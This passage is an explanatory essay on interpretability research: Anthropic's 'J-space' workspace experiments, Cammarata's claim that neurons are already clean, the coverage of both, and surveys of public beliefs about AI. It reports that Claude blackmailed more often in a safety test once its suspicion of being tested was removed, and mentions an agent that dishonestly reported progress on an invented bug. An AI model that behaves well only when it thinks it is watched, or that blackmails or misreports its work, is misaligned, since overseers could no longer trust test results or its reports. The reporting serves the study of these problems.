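The J-space part made up only about 10–15% of the variance in the reasoning patterns but produced most of the effect. The last row shows that the rest of the pattern had an effect mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space at later layers. These results are strong evidence that the words from the lens help to cause the answers, at least on short factual questions.

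The swaps still failed in three or four trials out of ten, and a broader test shows which kinds fail. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered as if each question were about China. They then tried similar swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 of the 48 between countries and none of the 48 between number words. At double strength, 101 succeeded. Swaps between animals rarely worked in this test, although the earlier spider swap had. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong patterns for them.

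*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's public summary, describes the France example and explains that information "gets written in once, and many different systems can use it". As with the Golden Gate Bridge, the public saw the case that works best, and the summary does not give the success rate for the other categories.

### Rhymes and silent arithmetic

The new paper also includes a rhyming example, which suggests, as Anthropic reported in 2025, that Claude sometimes represents a rhyme before it starts the line. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the J-space, the ending became "morning light". The wording before the rhyme changed too, as it had in 2025, but this is a single worked example and adds only a little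 to the earlier results.

The researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, and then "seven". The copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation. In 95% of a larger set of trials, the correct answer was among the lens's top five words at some point in the reply. When Claude also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruit, the figure fell to 72%.

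Anthropic presents this as evidence that Claude can control its J-space on request. The control conditions make that less clear. The target almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, but mentioning it without any instruction to think about it worked nearly as well as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about the target made hardly any difference. The best evidence of control is that the target appeared much less often when the researchers told Claude the target was irrelevant to the task.

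When Claude was told to suppress a thought and failed, the lens often showed "damn". The public summary describes this "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". Gurnee and colleagues are more careful, because they had not shown that the failure produced the word, and the instruction itself might have done so.

The copying experiment shows only that the lens can read the answer. A written sum provided the causal evidence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order as the layers went by. The researchers then swapped 63 in for two of these numbers in turn. If Claude really uses them as steps, the same number should lead to different answers depending on which one it replaces:

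63 in place of 21: 63 × 2 + 7 = 133

63 in place of 42: 63 + 7 = 70

Both predictions came true, which is hard to explain unless Claude does further arithmetic on the number in its J-space. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so even in a sum this short, the model seems to do the first addition somewhere the lens can't detect.

### How much it resembles a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude's J-space has five properties that people associate with conscious information: Claude can report what is in it, control it, reason with it, use it for many purposes, and do routine tasks without it. The first is partly true by construction, since the lens identifies patterns that lead to words, but the other four could have turned out false.

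To test routine tasks, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The swap changed Claude's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The results were similar across eight passages.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at every token across a range of layers. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But under the heaviest version of this treatment, its score on questions that required an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. It did much better at mathematics when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate steps were then on the page.

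The paper's use of "automatic" is somewhat circular. The researchers suggest treating a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space, and they admit that they cannot predict which tasks depend on it. If people had to say in advance which tasks were automatic, some of their guesses would be wrong, and the resemblance to human beings, who can walk without thinking about it but can't do long division that way, would look less tidy.

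A prediction about training is better evidence, because it could easily have failed. If Claude reasons with words it might say, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even when nobody asks it about the situation. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score unchanged.

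Like the human workspace, the J-space seems to be small, though estimates of its size depend on what one counts. Anthropic writes that it holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time". About 25 word patterns are typically active, but several may stand for one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at once, and one or two at any single layer. The blogger thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene also estimated perhaps six distinct concepts.

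The paper also has some evidence of broadcasting. Some layers amplify word patterns about ten times as much as random patterns. The researchers also found a small group of attention components, 1% of the total in the relevant layers, that are unusually good at passing word patterns from one token to another. When they switched off this group, Claude named a concept injected into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random components did not reduce the rate.

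The comparison is weakest on how the brain broadcasts information. Signals in the brain loop back and forth between regions, whereas a transformer sends each token through its layers once, in one direction. The researchers did not find the separate specialist systems that the theory describes. A transformer can also look up its own activations from earlier in the text, so it relies less on keeping information active. These differences do not cast doubt on the spider experiment, but they matter a good deal for conclusions about consciousness.

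### Does a workspace make Claude conscious?

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for report and reasoning, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as what pain feels like. The paper is about access consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues write that they "take no position" on its connection with experience. According to the public summary, the results don't tell us whether Claude "feels anything at all".

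An argument from the J-space to experience needs at least two more premises. The first is that global workspace theory explains experience itself, and not only which information people can report. The second is that the differences between Claude's version of the workspace and the brain's don't matter. Both are controversial. According to recurrent processing theory, for example, nothing becomes conscious until later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones, which would seem to rule out a transformer. Gurnee and colleagues reply that these loops may matter only because they give the brain more steps of processing, which a transformer gets from its many layers. They accept that their results are irrelevant to theories in which consciousness depends on biology.

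In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the strongest contents of its J-space. Claude still wrote fluently, but its language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe a person waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience, whether the experience is attributed to Claude or to someone else, so the result is not the direct evidence of experience that it appears to be.

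The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* makes the harshest criticism, calling the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". I assume nobody at Anthropic would call it a tracker of phenomenal consciousness, but the criticism has some force against readers who do. Since no result in the paper could have shown that Claude lacks experience, none could have shown that it has any. The claims about reasoning were falsifiable, because the researchers would have been wrong if Claude had still answered 8 after the swap.

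The same article criticizes the paper for arriving with "a huge social media push" and because it will probably never go through peer review. Anthropic did invite outside experts to comment, which partly serves the same purpose. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces two of them, Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that they had several rounds of discussion in May and June with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, while the researchers were still changing the report, partly in response to the two men's questions. Most company research gets less scrutiny before release, although Anthropic chose the experts.

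Outsiders can also try the method. Anthropic released its code and prompts, and Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience. The example confirms that the lens can run on another model, but not that the success rates for Claude would hold elsewhere.

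### What readers were told

An investment newsletter announced the research under the headline "Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box". The headline implied a complete explanation, but the lens describes less than a tenth of the variance in a model's activations. When the researchers used it to draw an attribution graph, most of the influence on the answer came from parts they couldn't name.

The headline of Tom's Guide's *We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us* added that Anthropic's AI "has created its own brain space". The researchers did find that the structure emerged in training without anyone designing it, but "created" suggests that Claude decided to make it. Au, in *Inside AI's mind*, a column for a Hong Kong newspaper, calls the J-space "a small thinking room" and places it in "roughly layers 38 to 92", apparently without realising that these numbers are percentages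 of the model's depth. He does report the caveat about feelings, then jokes that people should keep quiet about it because "the AI party needs the hype to keep going".

Lawyers heard about the paper from Forrest and Caravello, in *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Even with the question mark, "precondition" goes further than the paper, because a precondition is something consciousness requires, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the functions they studied are necessary or sufficient for experience.

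The Chinese site Huxiu was more suspicious. Its *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic separates function from experience, but argues that the title, the theory and the comparisons with people still suggest that Claude has an inner world. Huxiu sees this as a way to make the product stand out. It is speculating about the motive, but its point about presentation is fair. The paper's opening sentence compares the mind to an ocean, and the summary offers "a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying". A disclaimer several paragraphs later has to counter the strong impression these create.

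Huxiu also argues that the talk of consciousness drew attention away from a more important result about safety tests. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a version of the blackmail test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When they removed the word patterns for this suspicion, the share of runs in which Claude stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude's good behaviour in such tests therefore depends partly on recognising them, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the results.

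After the researchers erased Claude's suspicion, it still refused to blackmail in about 93% of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, but Huxiu wrote in its summary that Claude went straight to making threats. The word lists could also make Claude seem more willing to blackmail than it was. When Claude's suspicion was intact, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and even "murder" just before it replied, but Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of those 180 runs.

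## The claim that neural networks are "already clean", October 2026

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had misread the evidence that neurons behave this way. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

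Cammarata had helped establish the view he was attacking. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made one polysemantic neuron famous, and he started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons automatically. He called his new essay a working hypothesis and its audit of a language model preliminary, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, but some of his readers were much less cautious.

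### The cat-and-car neuron

The famous neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. It activates for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the 2020 paper used it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. In 2023, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used the same neuron to introduce polysemanticity to lay readers, then offered superposition as the explanation.

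Cammarata went back to a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times, asked what they had in common, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he told MIT Technology Review this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

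A theme that someone thinks of after seeing the pictures is weak evidence by itself, because a clever person can find a link between almost any set of things. Dean Ball, who helped write the US AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, gave an example in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, to show that an apparent jumble can have a hidden theme. He imagined a neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then revealed that Italy produces all of them. But a reader could probably find a theme for a random list too.

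The V shape has better support than that, because it also fits other images. The neuron is active for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron is not active for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If the neuron simply combined cats with cars, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to pool tables. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

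He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. This is a more modest claim than his earlier line that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A pure V detector would respond just as strongly to a V drawn on paper. A neuron that responds more strongly to cats and cars than to other V-shaped things is more complicated, and whether it has one meaning depends on how strictly "one meaning" is defined.

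### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

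This explanation is almost the opposite of superposition, because the network groups things it treats as similar instead of packing in unrelated things that rarely occur together. Cammarata says he helped propose both explanations and, like most of the field, believed in superposition until recently.

He thinks some neurons look polysemantic for more ordinary reasons, such as poor tools, poor explanations or a badly trained network. In one large language model, he found a neuron that was active mostly for "pr" but also for some Bengali and for web addresses containing Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

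Cammarata also recommends describing neurons without lists of nouns. He now thinks of a neuron as closer to a gate, and asks "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". His descriptions can be very specific, such as a neuron that tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

### Was superposition ever proved?

Other specialists support the more cautious half of this argument. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that nobody has measured how much each possible explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

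The best evidence for superposition came from toy models, in which the experimenters chose the features themselves. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which researchers trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 from a network trained on ordinary text. Only a few of the larger layer's neurons are active at a time. The imitation was close (normalized error 0.078), so a narrow layer can do roughly the work of one eight times as wide. This makes superposition more plausible, but it does not show that commercial models use it to the same extent, because the researchers forced the small layer to compress.

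Cammarata's stronger claim, that superposition did not cause polysemanticity in the early models, is harder to defend. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network that contains the cat-and-car neuron, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts, as one would expect if those neurons combined several features. However, Barez and colleagues note that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the result does not refute Cammarata's claim.

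Other researchers had already found that neurons were more useful than their reputation suggested. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. A description is sparse if a few units account for most of the result, even if a person can't tell what each unit does. Cammarata adds the claim that a person can tell.

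If he is right, researchers could often do without autoencoders and transcoders. They might still need autoencoders for the running total. It has far fewer numbers than the model has neurons, so concepts must share numbers there even if every neuron represents a single concept.

### Three percentages that do not form a series

The coverage cited three figures from Cammarata's work: 1.7%, about 70% and about 90%. These come from different tests, although listed together they look like rapid progress in understanding neurons.

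| | OpenAI's 2023 project | New audit of GPT-2 XL | New audit of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counted as a success | An explanation that predicts the neuron's activations well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that succeeded | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

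In 2023, OpenAI scored explanations of neurons by how well they predicted the neurons' activity. GPT-4 read pieces of text on which a neuron was most active and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. Given only this explanation and some other text, a language model then predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 was a perfect match and 0 meant the explanation had no predictive value.

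The 1.7% are the roughly 5,200 neurons whose explanations scored above 0.7. An explanation with that score accounts for about half of the variance in the activations:

0.7² = 0.49

This was the project's most generous measure, according to HeadTopics. It included texts picked because the neuron was very active on them. When OpenAI tested the explanations only on random text, about 0.2% of the neurons passed.

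Whether a neuron passes the test can depend on the explanation GPT-4 writes for it. Suppose a neuron's activations are 10 at "diy", 8 at "yourself", 6 at "homemade" and 0 at two unrelated words. If GPT-4 explains it as "text containing the letters iy", the predicted activations might be 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their correlation with the actual activations is about 0.63, so the neuron fails. A better explanation, "making things yourself", might give predictions of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0. That raises the correlation to about 0.95, and the neuron passes easily.

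Cammarata worked with much better AI tools in 2026, so some of the increase for GPT-2 XL probably reflects better explanations like this one. But he also used a different and easier test. A person can judge that "iy", "yourself" and "homemade" belong together without predicting any activations, and might reach the same judgment about a neuron whose activations nobody can predict. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are not enough to separate the effect of better explanations from that of an easier test. Sample size is a smaller problem, because with 500 neurons chance alone would rarely move the result by more than about four percentage points.

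The figure for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also uses a different unit. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two ends as separate poles, each with its own job. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on where he sets the thresholds.

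If 10% of poles fail, between 10% and 20% of neurons would have at least one failed pole. The share would be 10% if both poles of a neuron always fail together and 20% if they never do. The other 80% to 90% would have two clean poles, but even those neurons might do one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative, which many people would call polysemantic.

Hindustan Times compared the 1.7% with the 70%, which at least concern the same model. IBTimes UK rounded the 1.7% to 2% and put it directly before the 90%, and HeadTopics described the two as a "sharp contrast". The blogger thezvi warned readers that there had been no "apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%". A proper comparison would apply the 2023 scoring method, with today's tools, to the neurons in the new audits.

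### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of what counts as a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

The essay contains a partial answer to this, though Cammarata does not seem to have addressed it to Nanda. He wrote that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. In his view, the grouping is probably harmless because the network treats the meanings as similar. This may well be true, but it makes the claim harder to test. If the only evidence of similarity is that the meanings share a neuron, the argument is circular. Researchers could look for independent evidence, for example by checking whether later layers respond the same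 way to each meaning.

Nanda's other objection would matter even if every label were correct. He worries that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, to use the example in Hindustan Times. Someone who read the two labels separately would see nothing wrong. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, and it already has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons:

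307,200 × 307,199 ÷ 2 ≈ 47,000,000,000

Most of these pairs will not matter, but a list of labels is not enough to identify the ones that do. HeadTopics attributes to Nanda the related point that full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect to form circuits.

Cammarata expects a neural network to become easier to understand as researchers work out more of its parts. He compares it to a jigsaw or crossword, in which each solved part limits the options for the rest. He suggests that understanding the entire network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. On this view, a researcher who looks for "deception" will find a vague mixture, because deceptive behaviour is made of smaller pieces that nobody can identify in advance.

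The crossword comparison is helpful but slightly too favourable, because a crossword has a setter who made sure that the right answers fit together and most wrong ones don't. Labels for neurons could be wrong and still fit one another, especially if the same AI tools wrote all of them. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms, since a model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2–4% of those is 40,000 to 80,000. If dangerous behaviour is rare, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in 2025, the neurons behind it may be among the hardest to label.

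Cammarata called his own suggestion that reading neurons directly might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative". He argued more firmly that a network's own neurons should at least be part of the toolkit, and Nanda's objections don't count against that claim.

Outsiders cannot yet check much of this for large language models. Cammarata wrote that he had found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, and left the details to a companion paper. That paper does not seem to have appeared, so other researchers have no full account of how he sampled the neurons, where he set the thresholds or how often two auditors would agree. The essay has not been peer reviewed either.

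### Praise and coverage

Some of the most enthusiastic early readers worked at OpenAI. Ball wrote that it "may be one of the most important single days in deep learning history". A colleague who posts as roon thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history", and hoped that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could now become a normal science.

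Specialists were calmer. In a post quoted by the blogger thezvi, Evžen Wybitul complained that half of his feed was OpenAI staff from outside interpretability treating the essay as the second coming of Christ, and the other half was interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, calling it fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions, according to IBTimes UK, although thezvi thought Yudkowsky had become very slightly less pessimistic. The blogger considered the essay an important contribution and wrote that the hype "got rather out of hand in some places".

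Ball was much more careful when he wrote at greater length. In Hyperdimensional, a few days after the essay came out, he wrote that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it meant. He described interpretability as still very far from solved. Most of his optimism was about what developers could do if somebody solved it: switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating, and watch models at work with something like a near-perfect brain scan.

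The news reports mostly kept the caveats, though often only below the headline. Hindustan Times quoted an anonymous OpenAI employee's line about scientific history, then gave Nanda's doubts and concluded that the approach offered "a mere glimmer of light". HeadTopics reported that Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, had warned that nobody had verified the findings.

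The headline of Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* said that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI, but the article explained that he was offering an ambitious hypothesis and no definitive demonstration. It also translated the essay's title as "neural networks are already transparent", which changes the meaning. Cammarata's "clean" describes how a network divides its work among neurons, whereas "transparent" suggests that people can already see what the network is doing.

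In Romania, Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile* connected the theory to fears that AI could destroy humanity. It drew on a Business Insider report and quoted Andrew Curran, an AI commentator who had given up hope of any real interpretability before superintelligence but now thought it hard to overstate how big the discovery might be. The article gave a sensible reason for the interest: AI agents might now be able to hide their written reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recently warned. However, nobody has yet shown that labelled neurons can expose a lie.

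### Goodfire's business and its talks with OpenAI

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it stands to benefit if people come to believe that models are easy to interpret. Its main product, Ember, launched in December 2024 and lets customers inspect and steer models through their features, according to Contrary Research. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

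However, Cammarata's argument makes sparse autoencoders look less necessary, and Goodfire lists a project for the Japanese technology company Rakuten that uses them to detect personal information, so the essay is not simply an advertisement for what the company already sells. An earlier post on Goodfire's website, *the world inside neural networks*, said that networks often do not represent the world as "clean, linear directions". The researchers had studied a model of a car on a hill. When they moved its activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. The two uses of "clean" are compatible, because a neuron can have a single function even if the model represents position along a curve, although someone who has read both titles might think the company had changed its mind.

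OpenAI was interested in Goodfire before the essay came out. Its leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that he was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

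An OpenAI executive suggested that OpenAI buy Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation, or work with it in some other way. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which summarises The Information's reporting, says the two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

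On 17 November OpenAI announced a partnership with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they can study a model's internal signals during training and look for problems that ordinary monitoring might miss. The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish some of them.

People who read the praise from OpenAI staff in October could not have weighed it against these talks, which became public a month later. There is no evidence that Ball or roon knew about the talks or that the talks affected what they wrote.

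### A possible argument against regulation

It is unclear whether any legislator or official has used the essay. IBTimes UK concluded from it that arguments about public trust, oversight and regulation weaken if the inside of a model is easier to understand than people had claimed. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument in 2023 but had no research to cite, whereas a lobbyist repeating it now could cite an essay by a respected researcher and a figure of 90%.

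The figure would not support the argument, because a regulator wants to know whether a model will behave dangerously, and an audit of single neurons does not measure that. Better tools could even strengthen the case for regulation. If researchers could read most of a model's neurons, Amodei's objection that the methods were too undeveloped for compulsory scans would be harder to defend.

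## What the public believes about how AI works

Many Americans picture chatbots as working in a way that involves no black box at all. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. A blog post that reanalyses their data, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), gives these results:

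| What the AI is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

The second answer is the best one. Nearly half of respondents chose the database, so they were not guessing at random, which would have given each of the four options about 25%. The poll's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. Some chatbots do search the web before they reply, which may have made the database answer more attractive.

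The other three answers add up to 72%. If any of them were true, someone could easily find out why a chatbot had given a particular reply by checking the database, reading the script or asking the person. Somebody who believes one of them has no reason to be surprised that researchers can see inside a model, and may not realise there was ever a problem to solve.

Only 39% of respondents said that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Using chatbots did not seem to improve people's understanding. When asked what the AI is doing, 27% of regular users chose the right answer and 44% chose the database answer.

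People know more about how chatbots behave than about how they work. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53.3% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. People can learn this by using chatbots, but they can't learn what the model computes that way.

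Many people also overestimate what they know about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and found that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%. If respondents had to answer every item, these scores are about what random guessing would produce.

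Katherine Ognyanova, one of the report's authors, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge. The figures are consistent with this, but confident people may also be more likely to use AI every day. The sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between confidence and knowledge.

### Do people think developers understand their models?

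None of the questions reported from these surveys directly measures whether people think AI companies understand their own products, although this is the belief that an exaggerated demonstration would be most likely to change. Two of Eom and colleagues' questions come close. In one, only 24.5% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "are transparent about how they produce content", while 46.3% disagreed. But those who disagreed may have thought that companies keep their methods secret, rather than that companies don't understand their products.

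The other question was whether these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". 41.5% agreed, 33.3% disagreed and the rest took neither side. A person who agrees probably thinks that developers are in control, but developers can control a system without understanding it. Anthropic's researchers could make Claude talk about a bridge but could not explain most of its other answers.

A better question would be whether a chatbot's developers can usually explain why it gave a particular answer. The response options should include "don't know", because many people will never have thought about it.

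The public's views on regulation may not depend much on how people think AI works. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. If the Searchlight results still hold, many of the 59% believe that chatbots look up answers in a database. They must be worried for reasons other than AI being a black box, so a claim that researchers can now see inside it might not reassure them.

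### Do people think AI has feelings?

Survey results on what the public believes about AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 adults agreed in May 2026 that non-human entities, "e.g., animals, nature, or robots", experience feelings. Respondents could agree because they believe animals have feelings, without having an opinion about robots. Robots are also a poor stand-in for chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of 5,119 adults named chatbots as the first technology that AI brings to mind, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

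TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* describes an older University of Waterloo survey in which two-thirds of 300 Americans attributed "some degree of consciousness" to ChatGPT. That phrase could include both people who are sure ChatGPT is conscious and people who merely won't rule it out. When the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, asked a larger national sample in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, only about one in five said yes.

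In a study published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The typical respondent in each group thought it unlikely that such systems would exist by 2024, with a median estimate of 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers.

People who confide in chatbots may credit them with more intelligence and intention than other people do. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. In that group, 32% considered AI a lot smarter than themselves, and another 22% considered it a little smarter. In addition, 27% thought AI sometimes seemed to "want" to keep them talking. Some of them may believe that the chatbot has desires, while others may mean that the company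 designed it to prolong conversations.

### Can any of this be traced to a demonstration?

Nobody can tie these results to a particular demonstration, because none of the reported questions mentions one and the survey dates do not help much. Eom and colleagues finished their survey in October 2025, shortly before *60 Minutes* told viewers about Claude's "panic". Rainie and Husser finished theirs on 22 May 2026, three days before Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican. The Rutgers survey began on 5 July, the day before Anthropic published the "global workspace" paper, so most respondents could have heard about it, but there is no way to tell who had.

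The share of people who say they understand AI rose from 50% to 59% over a period that included the circuit-tracing papers, the television segment, the Vatican speech and the first weeks after the "global workspace" paper. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% over the same period. Since daily users are much more confident than other people that they understand AI, wider use is a simpler explanation for the increase in reported understanding than interpretability demonstrations.

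In surveys, some Americans attributed consciousness to ChatGPT well before Anthropic published its study of emotion concepts in 2026. The study therefore cannot have created that belief, though it could have strengthened it.

### What explanations do to trust

Experiments can separate trust from understanding, which surveys rarely do. In a study published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some participants saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw its formula, which multiplied each fact about the apartment by a fixed weight and added the results.

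People in the study who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, so they had learned how it worked, but they were no better at following the model when it was right. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

This result casts doubt on the idea that showing people how a model works will help them trust AI by the right amount. The participants could see the whole model, yet they were no better at judging when to rely on it. However, the model was a formula far simpler than a language model, and a regulator or safety researcher would have more time and training than the participants did.

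More recent experiments have used language models. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on answers that came with supporting explanations, whether those answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. In another 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

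The outcomes measured here were reliance and confidence, neither of which shows that anyone understood the model better. The model also wrote the explanations to support its answers, so they may not describe the computation that produced those answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly explained how it had added two numbers. An explanation can therefore increase trust even if it contains no true information about how the model works.

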